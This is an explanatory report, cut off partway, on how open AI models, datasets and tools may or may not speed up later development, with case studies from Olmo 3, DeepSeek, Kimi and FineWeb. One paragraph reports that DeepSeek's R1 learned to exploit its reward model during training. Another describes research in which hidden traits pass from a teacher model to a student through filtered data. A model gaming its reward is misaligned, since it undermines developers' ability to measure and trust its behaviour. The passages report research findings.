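# How open models, datasets and evaluation tools affect the pace of AI development

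## What is released, and what would it mean for releases to compound?

In artificial intelligence, an open release is work that its developer puts online for others to reuse. It may be a trained model, training data, a benchmark (a standard test with fixed scoring) or the software that trains and runs models. Hugging Face, a widely used website for sharing such work, hosted more than three million public models and a million datasets by December 2026, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Users added about two million repositories in the first ten months of that year.

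Supporters of open models often argue that releases compound, meaning that each one makes later ones easier to produce. If so, counting a release's downloads understates its value. But the argument tends to conflate the claim that open releases help developers who are behind to catch up with the claim that they move the frontier faster. The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly available model has reached. A follower can save a year of work by copying what the leader did last year, but this may not make the leader any faster. Judging either claim requires some knowledge of what developers publish, which depends on how they build a model.

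### From raw text to a working model

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research non-profit, published nearly everything behind its Olmo 3 language models, so their development is easy to follow from start to finish. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages in order.

Ai2's team started by gathering crawled web text and academic PDFs and removing duplicates, which left a pool of 9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). They then drew a mix of about 6 trillion tokens from the pool, choosing how much to take from each source and repeating the better documents. A developer can publish the pool, the mix, and the code that turned one into the other. Ai2 published all three, plus a 150-billion-token sample for people with less computing power.

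The next stage is pretraining. A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text, and the training software adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the errors. For the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion parameters, pretraining took about nine and a half days on 512 GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic) and then 35 days on 1,024. Two shorter stages followed: "midtraining" on text chosen for mathematics, code and question answering, and a stage on long documents so that the model could handle long inputs. The result is a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably do what a user asks. Besides the final weights, a developer can publish the training code, the logs, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

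Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoner. In Olmo 3, the model first imitates worked examples, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally attempts problems that a program can check, with training reinforcing the attempts that succeed. Others could reuse the worked examples, the answer pairs, the problems and the checking code.

Developers evaluate throughout the process, because they choose between recipes by testing small trial models. Small models often score no better than chance, so a good recipe and a bad one look alike. Ettinger and colleagues built and released a test suite that groups similar tasks and uses substitute measures that do change at small scale, along with a tool for finding test questions that have leaked into training data. The last step is serving, which means running the finished model for users. Anyone with the weights,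 suitable software and enough hardware can do it.

The final training of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 56 days and would have cost about $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That is the cost of following a known recipe, and developing the recipe cost much more. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the Olmo 3 family used 8.34 million GPU-hours, excluding synthetic data generation, and that 82.2% of them went to experiments, failed runs and comparisons between settings. In midtraining and data mixing, the share was 97.5%.

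Ai2 is small, but the pattern seems to hold at companies too. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs took 9.6% of research computing spending at OpenAI, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. So most of the work a later developer could hope to avoid is the search that precedes the final run. Released weights contain the result of that search but very little record of it.

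### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

People can use a closed model only through its developer's products or programming interface. A later developer can send it prompts and study the answers, or train another model on those answers, a practice known as distillation. Some companies also sell a limited form of further training. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) noted that OpenAI offered this for GPT-3.5, but that such services tend to cost more and allow less than working on the weights directly. If the company retires the model, nobody can repeat an experiment that relied on it.

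An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run, whatever else the developer withholds. The researcher Nathan Lambert listed Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, all from Chinese companies, as current examples in a Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models* (2026). Anyone with the weights can train the model further, compress it to fit smaller machines, or run it on confidential data without sending that data anywhere. The original developer cannot take the copies back. Kapoor and colleagues point out that without access to the training data, nobody can trace a bias in the model to a bias in the data, or properly check whether that data included the questions used to test the model.

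A fully open model comes with its training data and code as well. Examples include Olmo, Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, and SmolLM from Hugging Face.

The extra material can settle questions that weights leave open. Ettinger and colleagues give an example from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error step of post-training. Researchers who study it usually start from open-weight models with undisclosed training data. If that data contained the test questions, rewarding the model for the wrong things can appear to work as well as rewarding it for right answers, and the experiment provides no evidence about the method. So the Olmo team released a version after checking its reinforcement-learning problems against all the earlier training data.

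Newer releases cover more of the training process. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 published Olmicro, five small models with checkpoints from throughout training, so that a researcher can try a different recipe from any point. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a 16-billion-parameter model released with checkpoints from every major stage, the data mixtures and the evaluation procedures.

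*Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, compares model releases with ordinary software. A full recipe is like an operating system's source code, which a company can change and run again to get something new. Weights are more like one installed version of a program. The essay also reports that fewer and fewer open developers publish their base models, as opposed to the post-trained ones. That probably narrows what others can do, since a base model carries fewer of the first developer's choices about behaviour.

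Some releases fall between categories. Nvidia, for example, releases much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) deals with such cases by listing 17 components of a release, from datasets to evaluation code, and sorting releases into three classes. It also separates completeness, meaning which components a developer supplies, from openness, meaning whether the licences let people use them freely. A developer can supply many components under restrictive licences. Few prominent releases come near the top of any such scale, and most of what the public calls "open AI" consists of open weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for.

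### When a saving compounds

A saving can be large and still not compound. Suppose a hospital downloads an open-weight model and trains it further to summarise patient notes. This saves it the cost of building a model from scratch. If a thousand hospitals do the same, the total saving is a thousand times larger, but the next model still costs as much to build as it would have otherwise.

Releases can start to compound if one hospital publishes something that a model developer then uses, such as a cleaned dataset or a test that exposes a common error. The first release has then made a later one easier to produce, and if that developer also publishes, the process can repeat. Compounding requires releases to contribute to later releases in this way, so high download counts alone don't establish it.

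*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction, treating the ease of adapting the current model separately from the public spillover to later models. A spillover is a benefit that one developer's work gives to others who did not pay for it. A model could be easy to adapt but produce little spillover, or the reverse.

Lambert (2026) makes the most direct case for compounding in *How open model ecosystems compound*. Laboratories that publish detailed reports spare one another a good deal of trial and error, because most computing goes on research rather than on the final training run. Lambert thinks this helps explain how Chinese laboratories keep going on smaller budgets. He also concedes that the comparison with open-source software is weaker than it looks. Linux improves with use because its users find bugs and send back fixes, whereas users of an open model send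 back very little and its developer bears almost all of the cost.

Epoch AI, in *Keeping Up with the GPTs*, is more sceptical about how much experimentation developers can avoid by copying others. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final runs, which would be odd if they could simply copy other developers' findings. A rich laboratory can also copy from a poor one as easily as the reverse, especially when the poor one publishes its work.

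### A formula for compounding

Growth economists have a standard way to write down how existing knowledge affects the production of new knowledge. Adapted to open releases, it is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = d\,R\,A^{p}$$

*A* is the stock of usable open work, and *R* is the effort that developers put in. The left-hand side is the rate at which the stock grows, and the *d* in front of *R* is a constant that converts effort into output. The argument depends mainly on the exponent *p*, which measures how much earlier work helps.

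Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, explains why the formula uses the total stock rather than the stock per researcher. Ideas are nonrival, meaning a thousand people can use one at the same time without using it up. The same is true of a dataset or a file of weights. Jones's own version also raises *R* to a power, because two teams may unknowingly do the same work. Open publication could also reduce this duplication, even if it didn't change *p*.

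Take the simplest case, in which *A* starts at 1 and effort stays constant, with *dR* equal to 1 per year.

| Value of *p* | *A* after 1 year | *A* after 2 years | *A* after 3 years | Units added per year, at year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | about 20 | about 20 |

When *p* is zero, earlier work doesn't affect later output, as with the thousand hospitals, where savings add up but don't help produce further improvements. Developers add one unit every year, and the stock reaches 4 after three years. When *p* is 0.5, each release helps somewhat, and the stock reaches 6.25 in the same time. When *p* is 1, output rises in proportion to the stock, which reaches about 20. When *p* is below zero, earlier work slows later work, as when developers have already made the easy improvements. Compounding,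 in the sense used above, means that *p* is greater than zero.

This condition can hold even while percentage growth falls. At *p* = 0.5, for example, the stock grows by more units every year, but its percentage growth falls from 100% a year at the start to 40% by the end of year three. With constant effort, percentage growth is steady only at *p* = 1 and rises when *p* is higher. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to AI systems that help to improve AI. They report that past estimates for software and AI algorithms are below one unless some additional feedback loop contributes.

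For example, Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Jones's figures for the same technology nevertheless imply a *p* of about 0.8. Earlier work helped a great deal, but not enough to keep percentage growth steady without ever more researchers. Economists often say that ideas are "getting harder to find" even when *p* is positive but below one, as it is here. For the US economy as a whole, Jones's figures give a *p* of roughly −2.

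A rising count of open models does not by itself show that releases compound, because growing effort could also cause it. Chip density grew exponentially for decades because effort grew. If effort grows by 50% a year, the stock will eventually grow by 50% a year even when *p* is zero.

Cunningham and colleagues add that when a loop has several links, the strengths of the links multiply. Suppose 10% more open data makes experiments 5% more productive, and a 10% gain in productivity leads to only 2% more published work. The links have strengths of 0.5 and 0.2, so the whole loop has a strength of 0.1. If the developers who benefit publish nothing, the last link has a strength of zero and the loop stops, however useful the data was to them, though their private progress might still advance the frontier.

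It is hard to estimate *p* reliably. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) tried to fit formulas of this kind to software, including the open-source chess engine Stockfish. Researchers can miss inputs such as the computing power used in experiments, or ideas borrowed from a neighbouring field. Often, no measure of effort explained progress better than assuming that effort had no effect. Results for open AI releases are unlikely to be clearer, because even the unit of *A* is unclear, and a thousand near-identical copies of one model hardly amount to a thousand units of usable work.

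### Three tests for the evidence

The formula still helps sort the evidence, because a case for compounding has to pass three tests, and passing one is only weak evidence that it will pass the next.

Releases compound only if developers reuse them in later releases. This condition is the easiest to check, since model pages and technical reports often name the components used. The later work must also be public, because a company that builds a private product on an open model reuses it without adding to the stock of public releases.

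Reuse alone doesn't show that a release led to more or better work than would have happened anyway. A developer who starts from Qwen might otherwise have started from another model with little extra effort, in which case Qwen's release made only a small difference. Denain and Wu looked in company accounts for signs that learning from others saves work. A company that does so should need fewer experiments, so final training runs should take a larger share of its computing budget. The evidence covers only three companies and is inconclusive. MiniMax fits the prediction, with more than twice OpenAI's share, but Z.ai does not clearly fit. MiniMax's share also drops to about 12% when its video models are excluded, though that adjustment is probably too large.

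Showing that open work speeds up AI progress requires separating its effect from that of more money, chips and researchers, all of which have grown at the same time. It also requires distinguishing between progress by the leading developers and progress by those behind them. If open-weight developers take less time to match the leaders' scores, that supports the claim that open work helps them catch up. To show that it also speeds up the frontier, we would need evidence that the leaders themselves reached those scores earlier than they would have without open work.

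## How does a released model make the next one cheaper to build?

How much a developer saves by reusing a released model depends on what they reuse. Developers who continue training the downloaded weights avoid the cost of pretraining, while those who copy only the published design avoid some of the experiments behind it but still pay for all of the pretraining. Small teams mostly work from the weights, and laboratories that compete near the frontier mostly borrow designs and training methods.

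### Training, extending and shrinking downloaded weights

The simplest way to build on a released model is to fine-tune it, which means training it a little more on examples of the behaviour the developer wants. The developer still has to collect the examples, check the result and find hardware with enough memory. Training a model takes far more memory than running it, because the software stores several extra numbers for each parameter to work out how to adjust it. A common set-up takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 112 gigabytes, more than an 80-gigabyte GPU can hold.

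Low-rank adapters, known as LoRA, reduce this cost. The developer freezes each large matrix of weights, *W*, and trains only a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, *B* might have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The full matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers and the adapter 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Training needs extra numbers only for the adapter, so total memory is not much more than the 14 gigabytes the frozen weights occupy. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) applies the method to a reasoning model small enough to fine-tune on a single GPU. Adapters work well for a new style or a narrow task, and less well for teaching a large body of new knowledge. Each adapter also fits only one base model, so a developer who moves to a better base has to train new ones.

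To add a large body of new knowledge to an existing model, developers use continued pretraining, which resumes next-token prediction on new text. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) started with a 7-billion-parameter code model that their company, DeepSeek, had already built. They trained it on another 500 billion tokens, 56% of them from mathematical web pages. The resulting model scored 36.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 33.6% for Google's older Minerva, which is 77 times larger. The team did not have to teach the model language or programming again, but they still had to find the mathematical pages, which took four rounds of automatic searching and hand-labelling. Continued pretraining works best from a base model, which fewer open developers now publish.

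Quantisation makes a model smaller by storing each weight in fewer bits. A 70-billion-parameter model occupies 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 at 4 bits, usually with a small loss of accuracy. This makes the model cheaper to run, including to produce training data for another model. It doesn't make pretraining cheaper, but it works well with adapters. In 2023, researchers at the University of Washington combined the two in a method called QLoRA and fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on one 48-gigabyte GPU.

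Developers can save less in this way with the largest open models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the company already trained to work with 4-bit weights. Those weights still take up about 1.4 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) to serve the model. Few can afford to train K3 further, even though anyone may download it.

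### Using one model to teach or grade another

Distillation removes the need to pay people to write worked solutions. The developer still has to choose the questions, run the stronger model (the teacher) and obtain another model (the student) to train on the teacher's answers.

An open-weight teacher has advantages over a closed one. The developer can see the probability it gives to every possible next token, and these probabilities contain more information than the text alone. Its licence may also explicitly allow distillation. DeepSeek's licence for its R1 reasoning model does, according to the software company Modular, although the small models DeepSeek distilled from R1 keep the licence terms of the models they started from.

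A model can also rewrite existing text so that the next model learns more from a limited supply of good documents. *Kimi K2* (2025) compared training ten times on the same encyclopedia text with training once on ten rephrased versions of it. Accuracy on a test of factual questions was 23.8% with the repeated text and 28.9% with the rephrased versions. The paper does not name the model that did the rephrasing, so the experiment supports the technique but isn't evidence that an open release helped.

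A released model can also grade answers to help train the next one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek used V3, its earlier open-weight model, to build a reward model for R1, which scores how helpful an answer is. V3 compared pairs of answers, judging each pair four times with the order shuffled, and the team kept 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. This replaced a lot of human labelling, but the reward model's scores were not fully reliable. In the last stage of training, the team used them only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because R1 learned to exploit the reward model if training with it went on longer.

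### LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna

The first well-known chain of such reuse began in February 2023, when Meta released LLaMA, a family of base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to approved researchers. The weights leaked to the public within about a week. Meta reported that training on a trillion tokens took about 82,000 GPU-hours for the 7-billion-parameter model and 135,000 for the 13-billion one. At $2 per GPU-hour, those runs would cost roughly $165,000 and $270,000.

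In March a Stanford group turned the smallest LLaMA model into an assistant called Alpaca. They paid less than $500 for OpenAI's closed text-davinci-003 to write 52,000 instructions with answers. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100. In the group's own blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 times and the OpenAI model won 89 times.

Later that month, researchers from Berkeley and other universities released Vicuna. They built on Stanford's training recipe and fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. Training cost about $300. On 80 questions graded by OpenAI's GPT-4, Vicuna scored about 90% as high as ChatGPT.

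The Alpaca and Vicuna teams each spent less than 1% of the cost of training their base model. They could do this because Meta had released the weights, but closed models had written the answers in both teams' datasets, so open releases only partly explain the low cost. Vicuna reused Alpaca's work as well as Meta's, so the three releases form a chain.

The scores made the models look closer to ChatGPT than they were. Later in 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this kind of training in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Human raters liked the imitation models, but the models improved little over their base models on tests of knowledge and problem-solving unless the training data closely covered the task. A better base model helped more than extra imitation data. The cheap imitation training had mostly changed the style of the models' answers and did much less to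 add knowledge.

### From GRPO to DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's chain started with a training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which Shao and colleagues published in February 2024. Reinforcement learning has to judge whether an answer was better or worse than expected. The older standard method trains a second model, called a critic, to predict the expected reward, and the critic is often as large as the model in training. GRPO does without it. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, a program gives each answer a reward *r*, and the rest of the group sets the expectation:

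$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and score 1, while the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so *A* is about +1.7 for each correct answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

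GRPO saves memory and compute by dropping the critic. The model still has to write many answers to each question, and someone still has to supply questions whose answers a program can check. GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's MATH score from 46.8% to 51.7%.

DeepSeek then released V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, in December 2024. Training V3, including pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens, took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. The next month, the company published R1. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the team first applied GRPO to V3's base model, without training it on any worked solutions. In each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

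*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version published in *Nature*, gives a training cost of $294,000 for R1 in its supplement, about 5% of V3's. These figures leave out the cost of earlier research, which the Olmo 3 accounts suggest could be much larger than that of the final runs. Still, a laboratory that already had V3's base model could add strong reasoning for a small fraction of the base model's cost.

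So far DeepSeek had only reused its own work, which is not a spillover. Outside developers began to reuse it within weeks:

- **TinyZero.** Berkeley researchers reproduced the basic effect for less than $30, with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to solve an arithmetic game.
- **DAPO.** A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied GRPO to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model in March 2025. Their first attempt reached only 30% on AIME 2024. After four changes, including discarding questions on which the answers were all right or all wrong, they reached 50%.
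- **SWE-RL.** Meta applied GRPO to fixing software bugs, and its model solved 41.0% of the tasks in a human-checked version of SWE-bench, as *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports.

The DAPO result is the most informative about costs. DeepSeek had published the algorithm, GRPO, and the main idea, but the DAPO team still had to work out details that raised its score by 20 percentage points. It then released its code and data, so others didn't have to repeat that work. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, used DAPO instead of the original GRPO, an example of compounding as defined earlier.

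Small teams continue to build on GRPO. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a variant that beat the ordinary version by an average of 6.0 points across five mathematics tests, after a run of about 11 hours. The researchers could also download and test a rival team's model. A university group can afford such projects, but they involve very small models, and it is hard to know how many of their improvements would still help at the scale of R1.

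### Is it better to distil a small model or train it directly?

DeepSeek also used R1 to train smaller models. The original January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* presented six of them, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, built from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. DeepSeek trained them on 800,000 examples it had selected, according to *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025), which cites the model card. The smaller models were trained only to imitate these examples, with no reinforcement learning of their own.

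DeepSeek tested whether imitation was the better choice by training one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by imitation and another directly. The direct run lasted more than 10,000 steps.

| Training of the 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning directly | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
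| Imitation of R1's answers | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The distilled model scored higher on every test, including by 25.6 points on AIME. This is probably because a small model rarely finds long, correct solutions to hard problems by itself, so reinforcement learning has few correct solutions to reward. Distillation trains the small model on many such solutions generated by the teacher.

The result suggests that a developer trying to catch up on a limited budget should start by distilling a stronger open model. The developer then pays only to run the teacher and train the student, and avoids the expensive search for good reasoning. The table leaves out the cost of training R1, which makes sense for a developer who gets R1 free, but someone had to pay that cost first. The comparison therefore supports the claim that open releases help developers catch up, but it gives no reason to expect that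 distillation alone will produce a model better than the best teacher.

Two later results complicate the comparison. DAPO reached 50% from the same kind of base model in half as many steps as DeepSeek's direct run, so DeepSeek had not found the best settings. The improvement was only three points, though, or about one of the 30 questions on AIME 2024. Alibaba's QwQ-32B complicates the comparison more, because it reached 79.5% in March 2025 after extensive reinforcement learning. However, its training began from a model that had already had some preparation, and Alibaba did not disclose the data used for that, which may have included another model's answers. Direct training can therefore work well at this size, but it's unclear how well it works without any help from a teacher model.

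Developers can also combine imitation with reinforcement learning. DeepScaleR, another Berkeley project from early 2025, applied reinforcement learning to R1's smallest distilled model for about $4,500. The model's AIME score rose from 28.8% to 43.1%. Because it had already been trained to imitate R1, the model could solve enough problems to learn from its own attempts.

The balance may since have moved towards direct training. Lambert (2026) argues in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that post-training now depends more on a model's own experience than on finding the smartest teacher. If so, followers save less by downloading a strong model's answers and more by using published training methods and tasks that a program can check.

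### Copying a published architecture

A laboratory that trains its own model from scratch can still copy the design of someone else's. Two parts of DeepSeek's design have spread especially widely. The first is its version of the mixture-of-experts model, in which a large part of the network consists of many separate blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek's V3 model therefore uses just 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. DeepSeek did not invent mixture-of-experts, but its version, with many small experts and one that is always active, became a common template.

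The other part concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model uses information from earlier tokens. The software normally stores many numbers for each token, and with long documents these fill the GPU's memory. Multi-head latent attention (MLA), from DeepSeek's V2 model, stores a compressed version of these numbers. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* calculates that MLA reduces this memory use about 42-fold in the Kimi K3 layers that use it.

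Moonshot openly borrowed from V3. Its report on *Kimi K2* describes a similar design and compares the two line by line. Both have 61 layers and send each token to 8 experts, plus a shared one. Moonshot raised the number of experts from 256 to 384 because its experiments showed lower error for the same amount of computing. It also halved the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the mechanism) from 128 to 64. Keeping 128 would have required 83% more computing on long inputs for a small gain in quality. The *Kimi K2* announcement adds that Moonshot's earlier model, Moonlight, also had a V3-like architecture, so the company had some experience with the design before it scaled up.

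Copying the design also created work. Moonshot used a training method called Muon, which helped the model learn more from each token than the usual method would. But Muon sometimes let certain values in the attention layers grow out of control. A standard fix does not work with MLA, so the team had to invent another, which it published.

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, had a different problem with the same combination. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that MLA initially did worse than the company's existing form of attention. On HumanEval, a programming test, the small trial model scored 33.5% with MLA and 38.5% without it. Applying Muon separately to each attention head recovered most of the difference. Z.ai then changed the number and size of the heads because DeepSeek had chosen them to suit a particular Nvidia chip.

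GLM-5 also provides the clearest figures on how much training a later developer can save. DeepSeek had developed a second attention design, DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA). A small component called an indexer scores the earlier tokens, and the model attends only to the most relevant ones. On long inputs, this cuts the computation for attention by a factor of about 1.5 to 2. DeepSeek trained on 943.7 billion tokens to convert its own model to DSA. Z.ai needed 20 billion, about 2% as many, after a short warm-up, and found that the converted model roughly matched the original. These figures may overstate the saving, since DeepSeek might have trained for longer than necessary and Z.ai first ran a separate 150-billion-token trial on a smaller model.

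Z.ai's report also gives some idea of what the company would have done without DeepSeek's release. Its researchers tried four other ways to reduce the computation that attention requires, training each on 190 billion tokens. All four lost accuracy on long documents. On one test of finding information in very long texts, the best of them lost 5.7 points, while DSA lost 0.35, though with a different model. So DSA appears to have been better than Z.ai's alternatives at the time. The company still spent compute on the comparison, which fits the earlier evidence from Denain and Wu that followers run many experiments of their own.

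The borrowing continued with the next generation of models:

- **GLM-5.2** (June 2026) keeps both MLA and DSA. *LongStraw* (2026) examined its published configuration and found that only 21 of its 78 layers compute a new selection of tokens, while the other 57 reuse one from a nearby layer. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) cites this change in further work on DSA.
- **A.X K2** (August 2026), from the South Korean company SKT, has 688 billion parameters. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) credits DeepSeek for its indexer, which selects 2,048 earlier positions, or 1.6% of a long input, and combines it with a gating method from a different source.
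- **Kimi K3** (July 2026) uses MLA in 24 of its 93 layers and Moonshot's own Kimi Delta Attention in the other 69. It replaces V3's method of spreading work evenly among experts, which worked poorly with nearly a thousand of them.
- **Kimi K3.1 Pro** (November 2026) replaces those 24 MLA layers with DSA, according to Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

DeepSeek's early releases led to changes at Moonshot and Z.ai, and other laboratories can now use what those two release. Raschka reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash uses Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention alongside DSA, and that K3 compresses its experts in essentially the same way as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Lambert thinks this sharing gives Chinese laboratories a large advantage over Silicon Valley, where technical secrets spread mainly through private conversations.

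The technical reports are good evidence of reuse, because developers name what they borrowed and often explain why. They provide less evidence of how much this sped up progress. Moonshot estimates that K3 turns computing into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but that gain combines the effects of borrowed designs, Moonshot's own designs and better data, and nobody has published a breakdown. Closed developers can read the same reports, but they seldom say whether they use them.

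### What later developers inherit and what they still pay for

A derivative model usually inherits the limits of its base. In 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models solved more of the problems when given hundreds of attempts at each. This suggests that training had made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, but had not enabled them to solve many new ones. Researchers at Nvidia have found gains beyond the base model after much longer training, so the limit isn't absolute. Distillation can also add new ways of solving problems, but these come from the teacher model, which has its own limits.

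Faults can pass down as well. The first version of R1 often mixed Chinese and English in a single answer, which *DeepSeek-R1* attributes to the many languages in V3's training data. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered the model's scores. Some faults are harder to notice. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. Student models trained on the lists acquired the trait, even after the researchers had filtered out any visible reference to it. This generally happened only when teacher and student shared a base model. A developer who distils from a model with the same base may therefore be unable to find such a fault by reading the data.

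Legal conditions can also carry over to the next model. Lambert notes that Llama 4's licence requires derivative models to have "Llama" in their names, and that K3's requires a separate agreement from companies that earn more than $20 million and sell access to the model. DeepSeek's MIT licence has no comparable conditions.

A laboratory that wants to escape these limits has to pretrain a new base model, and published designs only partly reduce the cost. The computing needed for pretraining grows roughly with the number of parameters used per token times the number of tokens. By this measure, Kimi K2, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, took slightly less computing than V3. GLM-5 took about twice as much as V3, with 28.5 trillion tokens and 40 billion parameters used per token. Z.ai adopted DSA only after the main stages of pretraining, so it processed nearly all of those tokens without the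 savings from the new design.

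## What do open datasets add to later models and datasets?

A laboratory that pretrains its own base model needs trillions of tokens of text. Much of the raw text is free. Common Crawl, a non-profit, has published copies of web pages since 2007. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), its archive holds more than 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion every month. But most of these pages make poor training text, and developers must run many experiments to work out which ones to keep. An open dataset saves later developers from cleaning the text themselves. If its makers also publish their experiments, later developers can run fewer of their own.

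### From a web crawl to a training set

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how Hugging Face cleaned FineWeb, its 15-trillion-token dataset from 2024. The team tested each cleaning step by training small models that differed only in their data. They trained more than 70 models, using about 80,000 GPU-hours, or $160,000 at $2 an hour.

Building a dataset from web pages starts with separating the main text from menus and adverts. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text files, but these keep too much of the clutter. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports that models trained on these files scored 20.7, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Models trained on text from two better extraction tools scored 24.1 and 24.5.

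The FineWeb team then removed adult sites, pages that were not in English, and pages with too much repetition. This left 36 trillion tokens, many of them in near-identical copies of the same pages. Nobody can compare billions of pages pair by pair, so the team used a shortcut called MinHash. The software breaks each page into overlapping five-word sequences and computes 112 numbers from them. The chance that two pages agree on any one number equals *s*, the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in the two pages together. The software sorts the numbers into 14 groups of 8 and treats two pages as duplicates if they agree on a whole group. The chance of this is

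$$P = 1 - (1 - s^{8})^{14}$$

The method catches about 5% of pairs with *s* = 0.5, 77% with *s* = 0.75 and nearly all with *s* = 0.9.

Removing more duplicates did not always help. When the team removed them across all 96 crawls, only 4 trillion tokens remained and the models barely improved. In one crawl from 2013, the 10% of text that was kept was worse than the 90% that was deleted. Good pages probably stay online longer and reappear in later crawls, so the remaining text was mostly low quality. Removing duplicates within each crawl separately left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models. Further rules, such as dropping pages where few lines end in punctuation, reduced this to 15 trillion.

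Developers decide how much data to take from each source. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixes, fitted a formula that predicts test scores from the mix, and chose the mix with the best predicted scores. They also removed duplicates much more aggressively than Hugging Face, then repeated the best pages up to seven times.

### Early open datasets

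Google's C4, from 2019, contained about 160 billion tokens. EleutherAI's The Pile, from 2020, had about 300 billion and added books, papers and code to web text. In 2023 the company Together released RedPajama, which recreated the training data Meta had described but not published for LLaMA. Another company, Cerebras, removed duplicates from RedPajama and released the result as SlimPajama.

FineWeb started from the raw crawls but reused filtering rules from earlier datasets. It took its basic filters from RefinedWeb, an open dataset from 2023, and several more from C4. It also used rules from MassiveText, a dataset that DeepMind described in a paper but kept private. *GneissWeb* (2025) then used FineWeb as the starting point for another dataset.

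### FineWeb-Edu, an open dataset improved by an open model

Meta released the weights of Llama 3 in 2024 but kept the training data private. Hugging Face used the model to improve its own dataset, FineWeb. Penedo and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter version to score 460,000 FineWeb pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The prompt stressed school-level knowledge so that the model would not just give high scores to technical abstracts.

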